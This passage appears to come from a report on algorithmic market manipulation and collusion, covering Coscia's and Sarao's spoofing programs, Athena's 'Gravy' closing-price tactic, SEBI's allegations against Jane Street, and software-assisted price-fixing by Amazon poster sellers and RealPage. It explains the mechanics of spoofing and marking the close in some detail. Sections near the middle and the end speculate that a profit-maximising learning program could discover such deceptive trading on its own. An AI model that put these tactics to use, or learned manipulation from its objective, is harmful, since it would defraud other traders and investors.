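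Prosecutors have fared worse when they had less evidence. In 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former precious-metals trader at the bank UBS, after his lawyer attacked the case as "prosecution by statistics", according to Law360's *Ex-UBS Trader Acquitted Of Spoofing Scheme*. The verdict is weak evidence against using statistics to prove spoofing, though. The law firm Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) explains that prosecutors' own mistakes had left only a conspiracy charge, which required them to prove an agreement.

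Coscia and Panther had already settled with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, in 2013. They gave up $1.4 million in profit and paid an equal penalty, and the CME fined them $800,000. A jury convicted Coscia in November 2015 on six counts of fraud and six of spoofing, in the first criminal trial under the 2010 law. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison in July 2016.

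### Sarao's layering and queueing programs

Sarao traded mostly E-mini futures, CME contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. The futures industry body FIA (2015) reported that he began with a modified version of commercially available trading software. He also spoofed by hand. He admitted to his methods in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), which describes them in detail.

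Sarao's main program placed a block of sell orders, usually five, at successive prices starting at least two ticks above the cheapest existing offer. A tick is the smallest step the price can take. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the whole block with it, typically in less than half a second. A buyer would have had to go through everyone else's cheaper offers to reach Sarao's, and by then his had usually moved. His orders could therefore stay in view for hours, while Coscia's decoys had to be cancelled within milliseconds because they were close to the market price. On 10 March 2014, for example, Sarao offered 1,500 contracts worth about $140 million at 9:34 in the morning and cancelled them all at about 11:00, before any had sold.

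A second program let Sarao place false orders at the best price. When several traders offer the same price, the CME fills the earliest order first, and a trader who increases the size of an order goes to the back of the queue. The program added one contract to Sarao's order whenever others joined the queue behind him. This kept his order last nearly all the time, so all the orders ahead of it had to be filled first.

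Sarao admitted to gaining at least $12.9 million between 2009 and 2014:

| Method | Times used | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Moving block of sell orders | 3,653 | $9.67 million |
| Return to the back of the queue | 758 | $1.32 million |
| 2,000-contract orders placed by hand | 802 | $1.88 million |

About 15% of the money thus came from spoofing by hand. The 2,000-contract orders were the largest the exchange allowed, and Sarao usually cancelled them within two seconds. He could deceive the market without automation, but automation let him keep false orders there for hours with little risk that they would trade.

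Sarao's dealings with regulators are further evidence of his intent. In 2014 he told the FCA that he only "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, but he had placed nearly 20,000 of them.

British police arrested Sarao in April 2015. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to two of the original 22 counts, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and agreed to forfeit the $12.9 million. The spoofing count concerned the orders of 10 March 2014, because the law against spoofing did not exist at the time of the 2010 crash. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, in addition to the four months he had spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked her to spare him prison because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in finding other offenders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

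### How much Sarao contributed to the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about $1 trillion within minutes and then largely recovered. Sarao ran his layering program for a total of more than four hours and 25 minutes that day, according to the CFTC (2016). Until 1:40 pm Chicago time, its orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini contracts on offer and were worth between $170 million and $200 million, but only 81 of those contracts traded. The CFTC found that the orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, which it had argued since 2015 helped to cause the crash.

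The official report on the crash, published by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2010, did not mention Sarao. It emphasised the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, by a mutual fund company that it did not name (Waddell & Reed). The company used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster. By comparison, Sarao had perhaps 3,000 to 3,500 contracts on display, at that day's prices. On this account, the fund company's badly chosen selling rule did more damage than Sarao's spoofing, although the company was not trying to deceive anyone.

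The two explanations are compatible, because false sell orders could have weakened a market that the fund's real ones then overwhelmed. The financial lawyer Steven Lofchie reported in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao* that the CFTC's expert witness, the Berkeley finance professor Terence Hendershott, concluded that the layering program was active on the day and played a part. In the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, an FBI agent noted that the E-mini fell 3.61% during the last stretch of layering, from 11:17 to 1:40. That fall alone is weak evidence of Sarao's effect, since share prices were falling that day for other reasons and the complaint gives no estimate of how far they would have fallen without him.

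Sceptics point out that 6 May was an ordinary day for Sarao. According to Fortune (2015), he traded about $3.5 billion of E-minis during two hours that afternoon, but $7.6 billion the day before and $8.7 billion the day after. In FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, Lofchie argued from the CFTC's own evidence that if Sarao had done the same thing thousands of times, his conduct was habitual and did not cause the crash. He added that disinterested observers' analyses had already shown the CFTC's claim to be unsupported. The timing also counts against the strongest version of the claim, because the steepest fall came in the few minutes after Sarao had withdrawn his layered orders.

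Lofchie's argument from habit shows that spoofing alone was not enough to cause a crash, but it does not show that spoofing was harmless that day. False orders that do little in a calm market may do more when buyers are already scarce. It is therefore defensible to say that Sarao contributed to the crash, but not that he caused it. Nobody in these proceedings quantified his share. His guilty plea does not settle it either, because he could admit what he had done but could know no better than anyone else what the market would have done without him.

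### The prosecution of Sarao's programmer

In October 2011 Sarao asked Jitesh Thakkar, founder of the small Chicago software firm Edge Financial Technologies, to build a new version of the queueing program. Their emails appear in the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). Sarao explained that his existing version had begun to look "a little strange" because his order kept changing by one contract. He wanted it to change only when someone else placed an order of more than about 20. Thakkar's notes described an order that would alternate between 299 and 300 contracts. Edge's written agreement with Sarao recorded that "he doesn't want to be hit on the join orders", meaning he did not want those orders to trade.

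Edge received $24,200 for the work. Prosecutors alleged that Sarao made over $1 million with the program and that other traders lost over $10 million. They charged Thakkar, who had served on a CFTC subcommittee on automated trading, with conspiracy and two counts of aiding and abetting spoofing.

Sarao testified for the government at Thakkar's trial but denied that the two had ever agreed to spoof, according to FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of spoofing secures partial acquittal*. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge because there was not enough evidence of an agreement. Perkins Coie (2019) explained that, on the remaining charges, prosecutors had to prove that Thakkar knew, or had reason to know, what Sarao was using the software for. The jury split 10–2 in favour of acquittal, and the government dropped the case in April 2019.

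There are few obvious honest uses for an order that always returns to the back of the queue and, in Edge's version, also cancels itself as soon as any part of it trades. This is evidence of what Sarao wanted, but jurors could accept all of it and still doubt that a programmer building to his specification had worked out why he wanted it. Coscia's trial had not raised this difficulty, because the defendant was Coscia, who gave the instructions, and Park was a witness.

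The CFTC's parallel civil case ended in a compromise in which the regulator dropped its claims against Thakkar personally and Edge agreed to pay $72,600 (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020) includes a finding that Edge knew Sarao planned to spoof, but Edge neither admitted nor denied this, and it was never tested at trial. The affair therefore gives little guidance on when a programmer is responsible, beyond showing that suspicious specifications may not persuade a jury.

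### What the programs optimised

Sarao's layering program kept orders a certain distance from the best price, his queueing program kept an order last in line, and Coscia's followed rules about time and completed trades. None of them was built to maximise profit or anything else, and none measured how much money it made or changed its behaviour to make more.

Coscia and Sarao themselves found profitable deceptions by observation and trial, much as a reinforcement-learning program might, but they could also have understood that they were deceptions. Coscia told regulators that he had watched the screen for years and noticed that more trading tended to happen when one side of the market was larger, so he had a program built to make it lopsided. Sarao tried out a program, saw that it looked odd, and ordered a less conspicuous one. Sarao may not have been after money as such. Lawyers on both sides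 said he regarded trading as a video game in which the object was to collect points, according to The London Economic.

The cases therefore do not test the unethical optimization principle, since no program picked a strategy. They show that lucrative unethical strategies exist in real order books and can score very well when a program counts only trading profit. Coscia's apparent return was $1.4 million in ten weeks. That score would have left out his financial penalties, which exceeded $1.4 million, and his prison sentence.

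Spoofing also worked because other firms' programs reacted automatically to the order book. A learning program that trades against them could find the same weakness without someone like Coscia pointing it out. Investigators could then study its orders and cancellations, but they would have no testimony like Park's about a decoy and no emails explaining that the client doesn't want his orders to trade.

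## Pushing a reference price: Athena Capital and the Jane Street allegations

Coscia and Sarao misled other traders with orders they did not want filled. A trader can also distort a price by actually buying or selling. This normally loses money, because heavy buying raises the price the buyer pays and heavy selling lowers the price the seller receives. But it can make money if the trader also holds contracts whose value depends on that price.

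In 2014 the US firm Athena Capital Research settled charges that it had moved closing prices on the Nasdaq stock exchange in this way. India's securities regulator has accused a much larger US firm, Jane Street, of doing something similar to an index of bank shares. Jane Street denies it, and the case is unresolved.

### Why closing prices and index levels are worth moving

Many people rely on a share's closing price without having traded at it. Mutual funds and hedge funds use it to value their holdings, and their managers charge fees based on that value. Index futures and options pay out according to the level of an index, which an exchange calculates from the prices of the member shares. The price or level that determines a contract's payment at expiry is its settlement price. Marking the close means trading heavily near the close to move the price used to settle or value other contracts.

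Suppose a share index stands at 10,000 a few minutes before a trader's 10,000 put options expire. She bought the options for £10 each, and each one pays £1 for every point by which the index closes below 10,000. She quickly sells £20 million of the shares in the index, which pushes the index down by 0.4%, to 9,960. Because the price falls as she sells, she receives on average 0.2% less than the shares were worth when she started. The next morning, prices recover and she buys the shares back at their original price.

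| | If she does nothing | If she sells the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Index at the close | 10,000 | 9,960 |
| Payment on the puts | £0 | £400,000 |
| Cost of the puts | −£100,000 | −£100,000 |
| Loss on the shares | £0 | −£40,000 |
| Total | −£100,000 | £260,000 |

She loses £40,000 on the shares and makes £400,000 on the options, at the expense of whoever sold them to her.

More generally, suppose that selling Q pounds' worth of shares lowers the index by a fraction λQ, where λ measures how easily the price moves, and that the index later recovers. The trader loses λQ²/2 on the shares. If her options cover E pounds' worth of the index (£100 million here), she gains λQE on them. Selling therefore earns her an extra

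λQ(E − Q/2)

which is positive whenever E is more than half of Q. Real prices do not respond so neatly, and she may have to buy the shares back at a higher price. But the formula explains why this kind of manipulation is attractive where options are cheap and plentiful and the underlying shares are easy to move. An exchange can make it more expensive by settling on an average price over, say, the last half hour, because the trader then has to keep pushing for longer.

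### How Athena traded the Nasdaq closing auction

Athena was a small high-frequency trading firm in New York, with about $40 million in assets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, found that Athena manipulated the closing prices of thousands of stocks between June and December 2009. The SEC called this its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm (SEC, 2014).

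Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction at 4 pm. Investors who want the closing price can submit "on-close" orders, which trade only in that auction. If they submit orders to sell 50,000 shares of a company and to buy 40,000, there is an imbalance of 10,000 shares, and Nasdaq needs more buyers. From 3:50 pm, it publishes messages about such imbalances to attract the missing buyers or sellers.

Athena's programs responded immediately with an order to take the other side of the imbalance, in this case to buy 10,000 shares at the close. The order would trade only if an imbalance remained. The programs spent the next ten minutes selling shares on the ordinary market, to sell as many by 4 pm as they would buy in the auction. Athena called this accumulation. Zero Hedge's *HFT Firm Athena Engaged In Massive Closing Price Manipulation, Called It “Gravy”* quotes a long extract from the SEC's order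 that sets out the steps.

The business described so far is legitimate. Athena bought when the auction lacked buyers, and took the risk that the price would rise after it had sold. It made money if the auction price was lower than its average selling price. But the auction price had to be close to the price on the ordinary market just before 4 pm, so Athena could lower the price at which it was about to buy by selling heavily on that market at the last moment.

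The program that did this was called Gravy. Suppose Athena sells 4,000 of its 10,000 shares gradually at $20.00. Gravy sells the other 6,000 in the last two seconds at an average of $19.98, driving the price down to $19.96. Athena then buys all 10,000 in the auction at $19.96. It makes $160 on the first batch and $120 on the second, $280 in all. (The formula above gives the same result: $0.04 × (10,000 − 6,000/2) = $280.) If the price had stayed at $20.00 throughout, Athena would have made nothing.

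The investors selling 50,000 shares at the close would receive 4 cents less per share, a loss of $2,000. Most of that money would go to the other buyers in the auction, who had done nothing to bring the price down. The victims of marking the close can therefore lose several times what the manipulator gains.

These invented figures are not far from the real ones. In August 2008, an Athena analyst reported that an early version of Gravy had made $5,300 that day on 33 stocks, or about $160 each. The largest percentage move was 0.41%. In the period covered by the SEC's findings, Athena did nearly 60% of its accumulation in the last two seconds. In those seconds, it accounted for an average of 73% of Nasdaq's volume in the stocks it was trading, according to a press report reposted on MQL5, a website for algorithmic traders.

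Gravy also created the risk that other firms' orders would fill the imbalance first. Athena would then still have to buy the 10,000 shares it had already sold, after helping to push their price down. It therefore added programs called Collars, which gave its auction orders priority over competing ones. More than 98% of those orders were then at least partly filled. According to an internal message quoted in Themis Trading's *Athena* (2014), Athena could have "some aggressive gravy" if it knew it had "a 100% chance of getting the fill".

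### Evidence that Athena meant to move the price

Athena wanted its orders to trade, and they did, so investigators could not use cancellations as evidence of intent as they had with Coscia. Trading late can also be innocent, because an imbalance may shrink before the close, and a cautious firm might wait until it knows how many shares it will get in the auction.

Athena's own messages make that explanation hard to accept. In August 2008 employees compiled a spreadsheet of how far Gravy had moved each stock's price. In April 2009 a manager noticed that Gravy had done only about a quarter of one accumulation and had not affected the price. He told another manager and the chief technology officer to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size", according to Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014).

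Another message contained a complaint about "extremely poor prices" when Athena had skipped its last-second burst and so had "no price impact at all". Traders ordinarily try to avoid moving the price against themselves, so a trader who is disappointed not to have moved it must be gaining from the movement elsewhere.

The best-known message is less conclusive. Nasdaq had sent an automated warning that it would report to FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, any suspicious attempts to manipulate closing prices. Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it to the two managers and wrote, "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose." He evidently feared that regulators would object to the strategy, but a firm that believes its trading is lawful may also want to avoid an investigation. The SEC found that this fear, along with the trading risks, led Athena to limit how far it pushed prices.

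The legal question was whether genuine trades could amount to fraud. White & Case's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014) explains that US courts look for a false pricing signal, which leads investors to believe ordinary supply and demand set the price. On that reasoning, real orders can deceive investors as spoof orders can, if the trader places them to create an artificial price.

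Athena neither admitted nor denied the findings. It told the press that its trading had "helped satisfy market demand for liquidity" when that demand was unprecedented, and that it had stopped several years earlier, mainly because the demand had fallen. This is a reasonable defence of the orders it placed in the auction, since Nasdaq was asking for them, but it does not explain why managers wanted the selling on the other side to be large enough to affect the price.

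The evidence of intent is therefore strong for a case that never went to trial, although the SEC chose which messages to quote and Athena did not contest them in court.

Athena paid a $1 million penalty, and the SEC did not name any Athena staff. Themis Trading, a brokerage that often criticises high-frequency firms, called this an insult, noting that the SEC had fined another firm $450,000 in 2003 for helping one customer mark the close in a single stock. Zero Hedge claimed that Athena had made tens of millions of dollars, but gave no source. If the $5,300 day in 2008 was typical, Athena would have earned roughly $800,000 over the approximately 150 trading days from June to December 2009. One day's profit from an early version of the program is a poor basis for an estimate, so it is unclear whether the penalty exceeded the gains.

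The SEC also took five years to bring the case. White & Case suggested that the volume of high-frequency trading data slows investigators, or that the SEC had only recently begun to pay attention to such firms. Either would have made the expected penalty look smaller to a firm deciding in 2009 whether to run a program like Gravy.

### What SEBI alleges against Jane Street

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025). It accused four Jane Street companies of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of leading Indian bank shares, on days when index options expired. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports that the alleged manipulation took place on 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI issued the order before hearing Jane Street's side, so its findings are provisional.

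SEBI alleged two patterns. In the first, Jane Street bought large amounts of the index's member shares and related futures in the morning, which supported the index. Meanwhile, it built up a position in index options that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day, it sold the shares and futures.

If SEBI is right, the morning purchases made the index artificially high, so other traders paid too much for call options, which gain when the index rises, and sold put options for too little. Jane Street could therefore take its options position at favourable prices. Selling those shares in the afternoon would then have pushed the index down and made that position more valuable. Jane Street would probably have lost money on the shares, since it would have bought them while raising the price and sold them while lowering it.

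The order's main example is Jane Street's trading on 17 January 2024. According to LatestLY, SEBI alleged that the firm bought over 43.7 billion rupees (more than $500 million) of Bank Nifty shares and futures in the first half of that day's session, then reversed the purchases by selling aggressively.

The second alleged pattern is closer to what Athena did. SEBI accused Jane Street of trading heavily in the shares and futures near the close on expiry days, to move the level at which its options would settle. This requires only a large options position and enough trading late in the day to change the settlement, with no earlier purchases to raise the index.

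SEBI calculated unlawful gains of 4,843.57 crore rupees, or about $570 million. That is about 11% of the 43,289 crore rupees that SEBI said Jane Street made from index options over the 27 months, according to The Week's *Sebi bans Jane Street entities for alleged expiry-day index manipulation* (2025). By SEBI's figures, most of the options profit came from trading that its order does not treat as unlawful.

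The 43,289 crore is worth about $5.1 billion at the same exchange rate, but Fortune (2025) reported total trading gains in India of only $4.3 billion over more than two years. If both figures cover the same period, Jane Street lost about $0.8 billion on other trades, presumably including shares and futures. SEBI's theory predicts losses on shares and futures, but so does ordinary hedging, in which a trader holds one position partly to offset another. The totals therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

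SEBI barred the four companies from Indian securities markets and ordered them to keep the full sum in an escrow account while the case continued. They deposited the money on 14 July 2025 but reserved their right to challenge the order, so the deposit is not an admission. The bar then lapsed under the order's terms, as SEBI confirmed a week later in *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). This does not mean that SEBI had changed its mind.

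### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street disputed the findings within days, and has described the trades as index arbitrage. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close equivalent, where it is expensive. Suppose the prices of an index's member shares put it at 50,000, while the prices of its options imply 50,100. A trader can buy the shares and use options to sell the index at 50,100. If she holds both until the options expire, she earns about 100 points whether the index rises or falls. Her trades also help other investors by bringing the two prices closer together.

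She now holds shares and an options position that gains if the index falls, which is the combination that SEBI considers suspicious. She also has a good reason to sell the shares later the same day, because the options expire at the close and she no longer needs the shares to offset them after that. An honest arbitrageur might therefore buy shares in the morning, sell them later and trade heavily near the close.

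The relative size of the two positions helps to distinguish arbitrage from manipulation. If the shares and the options cover the same amount of the index, a 1% fall costs the trader as much on the shares as it earns her on the options. If the options cover five times as much, the same fall earns her a net 4% of the value of the shares. Arbitrage explains the first case much better than the second. Oxford Law Blogs summarised SEBI's allegation as trading that distorted the index to benefit Jane Street's "massive options positions", which suggests that SEBI is alleging the second case. But a large options position can also be an honest bet that the index will fall. Positions of equal size would not completely clear Jane Street either, because Athena's purchases and sales were also supposed to match, and it still gained by moving the closing price.

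In arbitrage, the gap between options and shares comes first and the trader responds to it. In the first pattern, according to SEBI, Jane Street's own buying raised the index, and the favourable options prices followed. Records of who traded what, and when, might show whether the gap or the buying came first.

Jane Street also argues that the authorities had already cleared it. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports on a hearing at the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI. Jane Street's lawyer cited reviews by the National Stock Exchange (NSE) in November 2024 and by SEBI's surveillance department a month later. Both reportedly found no evidence that its trades had influenced index prices to benefit its options positions, and advised against further action.

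If that is accurate, it is a serious point in Jane Street's favour, because the reviews covered nearly the same question as the order and reached the opposite conclusion. But by Jane Street's own count, the NSE examined only 16 of the order's 27 months and the surveillance department 17. Neither could have examined trades from early 2025. The public account of both reviews also comes largely from Jane Street's lawyers, who are asking for the correspondence behind the first review.

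SEBI nevertheless set up a team from several departments in December 2024 to look at the trades again. Jane Street believes this was prompted by a complaint from a hedge fund based in the United Arab Emirates, and says the fund also met a member of SEBI's board in person. According to LatestLY, the case arose from press reports in April 2024 about legal disputes over Jane Street's strategies in India. Both accounts could be true, since the reports could have led to the first reviews and the complaint to the later team. A complaint from a rival would have no bearing on whether Jane Street moved the index.

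### The appeal over documents

Jane Street says it can't answer the order properly without documents that SEBI has withheld. It wants order logs that show counterparties, times, prices and quantities, as well as the correspondence with the NSE. SEBI replied that it had already handed over everything it relied on, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. It had removed the counterparties' identities, which it considered irrelevant because it does not accuse Jane Street of colluding with them.

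SEBI's argument is stronger against the request for names than against the request for times and prices. The times and prices would help show whether a price gap existed before Jane Street traded. The names might also be useful if they showed that another large trader was pushing the index at the same time.

After an adjournment in February 2026, the tribunal heard the parties in September and October. Jane Street again denied manipulation at the 5 October hearing, according to the Deccan Chronicle headline *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). On 21 October the tribunal reserved its order for a later date.

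That decision concerns only the documents, and the claim that Jane Street manipulated the index remains an allegation. More than 15 months after the interim order, SEBI told the tribunal that its case was still at the investigative stage. In 2025 SEBI was also examining Jane Street's trades in other indices, according to National Herald's *Jane Street manipulated markets through complex trades on expiry days*.

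### How far algorithms chose the trades

People at Athena chose how the firm traded. In early 2009 a manager described the "desired accumulation pattern" as a burst of buying or selling, then a steady pace, then "a crescendo". Staff called the first part Meat and the last part Gravy. They measured Gravy's effect on prices and told each other when Gravy was too small. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that the program discovered the tactic or adjusted itself to earn more. Staff compared results and refined the method, and the program let them apply it to many stocks in the same two seconds.

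Much less is known about Jane Street's programs. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, calls the company an "algo trading firm", and Business Standard calls it a high-frequency trader. These labels do not reveal whether a person or a program decided to buy bank shares on the morning of 17 January 2024, or what any program involved was built to maximise. SEBI alleges a "highly coordinated and strategic" scheme, in LatestLY's summary, which implies that people planned it. Jane Street's defence also implies human planning, since firms adopt index arbitrage deliberately. So even a final ruling against Jane Street would not, without further evidence, show that an algorithm had learned to manipulate.

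The two cases do show what a program's objective must include for it to learn this kind of manipulation. If a program trades only shares and is rewarded only for the profit on them, selling them at a loss to move an index lowers its reward. If the reward also includes the profit on options on the index, the same sale can raise it. Firms have good reason to count the two together, because a hedge is supposed to lose money when the position it protects makes money. A ban on loss-making trades would therefore prevent hedging as well as manipulation.

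## Pricing software used by competitors: Amazon poster sellers and RealPage

Athena could move a closing price alone, but collusion takes at least two firms, and software can help them in more than one way. Two British poster sellers agreed by phone and email not to undercut each other on Amazon, then set their separate pricing programs to keep the agreement. The US Justice Department accuses the software company RealPage and several large landlords of a less familiar arrangement, in which competing landlords gave RealPage their confidential data and its programs then recommended rents to all of them.

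### How repricing software works on Amazon

Several sellers can offer the same poster on one Amazon listing. Sellers with thousands of products cannot watch every rival by hand, so many use repricing software, which collects competitors' prices and applies rules the seller has chosen. *United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal charge against an executive of a Californian poster seller, describes this software. A common rule is to undercut the cheapest rival by a fixed amount, but never go below a set minimum. The seller also sets a maximum price for when there is no rival to undercut.

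Two such programs can bring a price down fast. Suppose two sellers start at £3.94 and take turns undercutting each other by 25p, with one cut every 15 minutes, and neither will go below £2.59. The price reaches that minimum in an hour and a half, and most of the profit is gone. Buyers benefit, but the sellers have a reason to want the undercutting to stop.

### How Trod and GB eye programmed their agreement

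The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reconstructed the best-documented case from emails and interviews. According to its *Case 50223* (2016), GB eye, a Sheffield company, produced posters of bands, films and football clubs. Trod, an online toy seller in Birmingham, bought them wholesale and resold them. In 2010 GB eye began selling on Amazon itself and undercut Trod. Trod complained, and GB eye did not want to lose Trod, its largest independent web customer.

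GB eye's online sales employee first tried competing less on price on his own. On Monday 14 March 2011 he counted 231 orders, compared with 416 a week earlier. He and a senior manager at Trod then agreed not to undercut each other. He told colleagues the plan was to "put prices up and share the sales".

He tested the arrangement by hand on 30 products, but GB eye sold far too many products to continue that way. Trod's manager had mentioned repricing software, so he bought some. The software went live on 14 April, and he reported that GB eye now charged the same as Trod on 99% of listings.

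The two firms used different programs with different settings. GB eye entered Trod's Amazon seller number into a rule that matched Trod's price whenever Trod was the cheapest seller. Trod put GB eye on an "ignore list", so that its program set prices as if GB eye were not there. Both remained free to undercut everyone else, and each other too if a third seller was cheaper. With GB eye's original 25p undercut, the rules worked like this:

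| Other sellers' prices | GB eye's price under its ordinary rule | GB eye's price under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trod £3.99 | £3.74 | £3.99 |
| Trod £3.99, third seller £3.75 | £3.50 | £3.50 |

These settings could also raise prices. If only Trod and GB eye sold a poster, Trod's program had no competing price to respond to, so it set its maximum price, and GB eye's program matched it. In February 2012, Trod's software supplier put GB eye back on the ignore list after a fault and reported that the first product it checked had gone to the maximum price.

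The two firms therefore also had a reason to discuss their maximum prices. In June 2011 Trod's manager complained that GB eye's mini posters were priced well below market value, since Trod's own maximum was £5.09 including postage. GB eye's employee replied that the recommended retail price was £1.99 and that GB eye's highest price anywhere worked out at £4.24, but he offered to raise his maximum anyway.

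### What happened when the software misfired

The partners distrusted each other from the start. On 23 March 2011 GB eye raised its prices overnight as promised, but Trod's program kept undercutting them. To find out whether Trod had switched the program off, GB eye cut about five of its prices to Trod's level, and Trod's prices fell again. Trod's manager then found that the software had failed to save GB eye on the ignore list. A few weeks later he called GB eye's employee a liar and threatened to take GB eye off the list and "sell all of your posters at a loss".

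A more serious fault appeared in August 2012, when Amazon changed the interface through which outside programs read its data and GB eye's software could no longer retrieve seller numbers. Unable to recognise Trod, the software applied its ordinary undercutting rule instead of the matching rule. The problems continued, and in late September Trod removed GB eye from its ignore list. Trod's manager wrote, "Prices are collapsing now."

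GB eye's employee answered by email that he had no reason to cheat, because he knew Trod would "turn off your software, undercut us and lose us sales". The two shops in the opening example stay at £10 for the same reason. On 5 October he set his program to match the cheapest seller until someone found a proper fix. This stopped GB eye from undercutting Trod, but it also stopped GB eye from undercutting other sellers, and it lost sales to them.

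The CMA considered the offence more serious because of the software, since automation makes it harder to cheat on a cartel. That is true while the software works, because a rule that runs every few minutes makes it hard to undercut a partner by a few pence unnoticed. But when it failed, Trod could not tell whether the cause was a fault or cheating, and it retaliated. The partners then had to contact each other to restore the agreement, and their emails later helped to prove the case against them. More reliable software would have left less of this evidence. GB eye's employee told the CMA that gaps in the correspondence might simply mean that everything was working.

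### The penalties, and the case against David Topkins

GB eye reported the arrangement to the CMA in July 2015 and received immunity. Trod admitted its part and accepted a fine of £163,371. To calculate the fine, the CMA took 26% of Trod's yearly sales of posters and frames on Amazon UK, which it estimated at between £200,000 and £400,000, multiplied the result by 4.25 for the length of the infringement in years, and then made adjustments that reduced the total. Trod had gone into administration and stopped trading before the decision in August 2016. That December its managing director, Daniel Aston, undertook not to act as a director of any UK company for five years, according to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* (2016).

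US prosecutors criminally pursued price-fixing of posters on Amazon's marketplace. David Topkins, a director at a Californian seller, admitted agreeing prices with other poster sellers between about September 2013 and January 2014. The US Department of Justice alleged that the conspirators agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms, and that Topkins wrote code instructing his company's software to follow the agreement. The conspirators also exchanged price and sales information to check that the agreement was working.

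In the plea agreement, the Department of Justice and Topkins put the affected sales at only $575,000, and prosecutors recommended the minimum fine of $20,000. The sentencing guidelines suggested 6 to 12 months in prison, which his cooperation could reduce. Bill Baer, the department's head of antitrust, said when the case was announced in April 2015 that the department would not tolerate such conduct "in a smoke-filled room or over the Internet", according to the department's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*.

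Trod pleaded guilty in the US in August 2016, and Aston in January 2019, after police arrested him in Spain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing; Sentenced to Six Months* reports that the court credited him for the more than five months he spent in Spanish custody.

The evidence that these sellers intentionally agreed is about as strong as evidence of collusion gets, but there is much less evidence of how much buyers overpaid. The CMA classed the agreement as one whose purpose was to restrict competition, so it did not have to measure the effect on prices. A cheaper third seller could also always bring a listing's price down.

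Much like Coscia's program, the poster sellers' programs followed rules and did not estimate demand or profit. People designed the conduct, even though each firm bought its program off the shelf. GB eye's supplier had helped to configure the matching rule, and the CMA considered investigating whether the supplier had facilitated the agreement, but decided that this was not a priority. In the RealPage case, the supplier is the main defendant.

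### What landlords gave RealPage and how it recommended rents

RealPage, based in Texas, sells software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. The Justice Department and eight states sued it on 23 August 2024 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*). They later added six property management companies as defendants. The complaint covers the products AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO).

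Landlords allegedly supplied information that competitors normally keep from each other. JD Supra's *DOJ Alleges Illegal Rental Price-Fixing in Antitrust Case* lists rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and whether tenants accepted them, and future occupancy. A rival can look up advertised rents, but normally not the rent a tenant finally agreed to or how many flats will be empty in two months.

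According to the complaint, AIRM used this information both to train its model and to recommend rents. In training, competitors' data helped set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns data into a price. AIRM and YieldStar both used competitors' data to recommend a rent for each floor plan, such as a one-bedroom flat of a certain size, and then a price for each flat. LRO relied mainly on landlords to enter data about their competitors, so the allegation about pooled confidential data fits LRO less well.

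Pooled data could raise rents even if the software only tried to maximise each landlord's own revenue. Suppose two buildings of 100 flats compete for the same tenants, both are full at $1,000 a month, and each is considering $1,050:

| | Flats let in one building | Its monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| It alone goes to $1,050 | 90 | $94,500 |
| Both go to $1,050 | 98 | $102,900 |

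A landlord who expects the other to stay at $1,000 should stay too. But if she can see that the other is going to $1,050, she should follow, because undercutting would bring in no more than the $100,000 a full building already earns. The landlords can both raise rents without promises or threats of retaliation as long as each knows what the other is about to do, and a program with both landlords' data can supply that information.

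Training on the pooled data could have a similar effect. If landlords using the same software have usually raised rents together, the records might show that a building loses only two tenants after a 5% increase. A model trained on those records could then recommend the increase to a landlord who would lose ten tenants by raising rents alone. This could happen without anyone programming the software to collude. The example shows only that the effect is possible. Proving that RealPage's models behaved this way would require evidence from the models and their data.

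Any such effect would be stronger if more landlords used the software. The complaint put RealPage's share of the market for commercial rent-setting software at about 80% and described a "self-reinforcing feedback loop", according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. More landlords supply more data, which makes the product more useful and harder for another software company to match. These allegations were part of a separate claim that RealPage had monopolised the market.

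### Optional recommendations and obstacles to cutting rents

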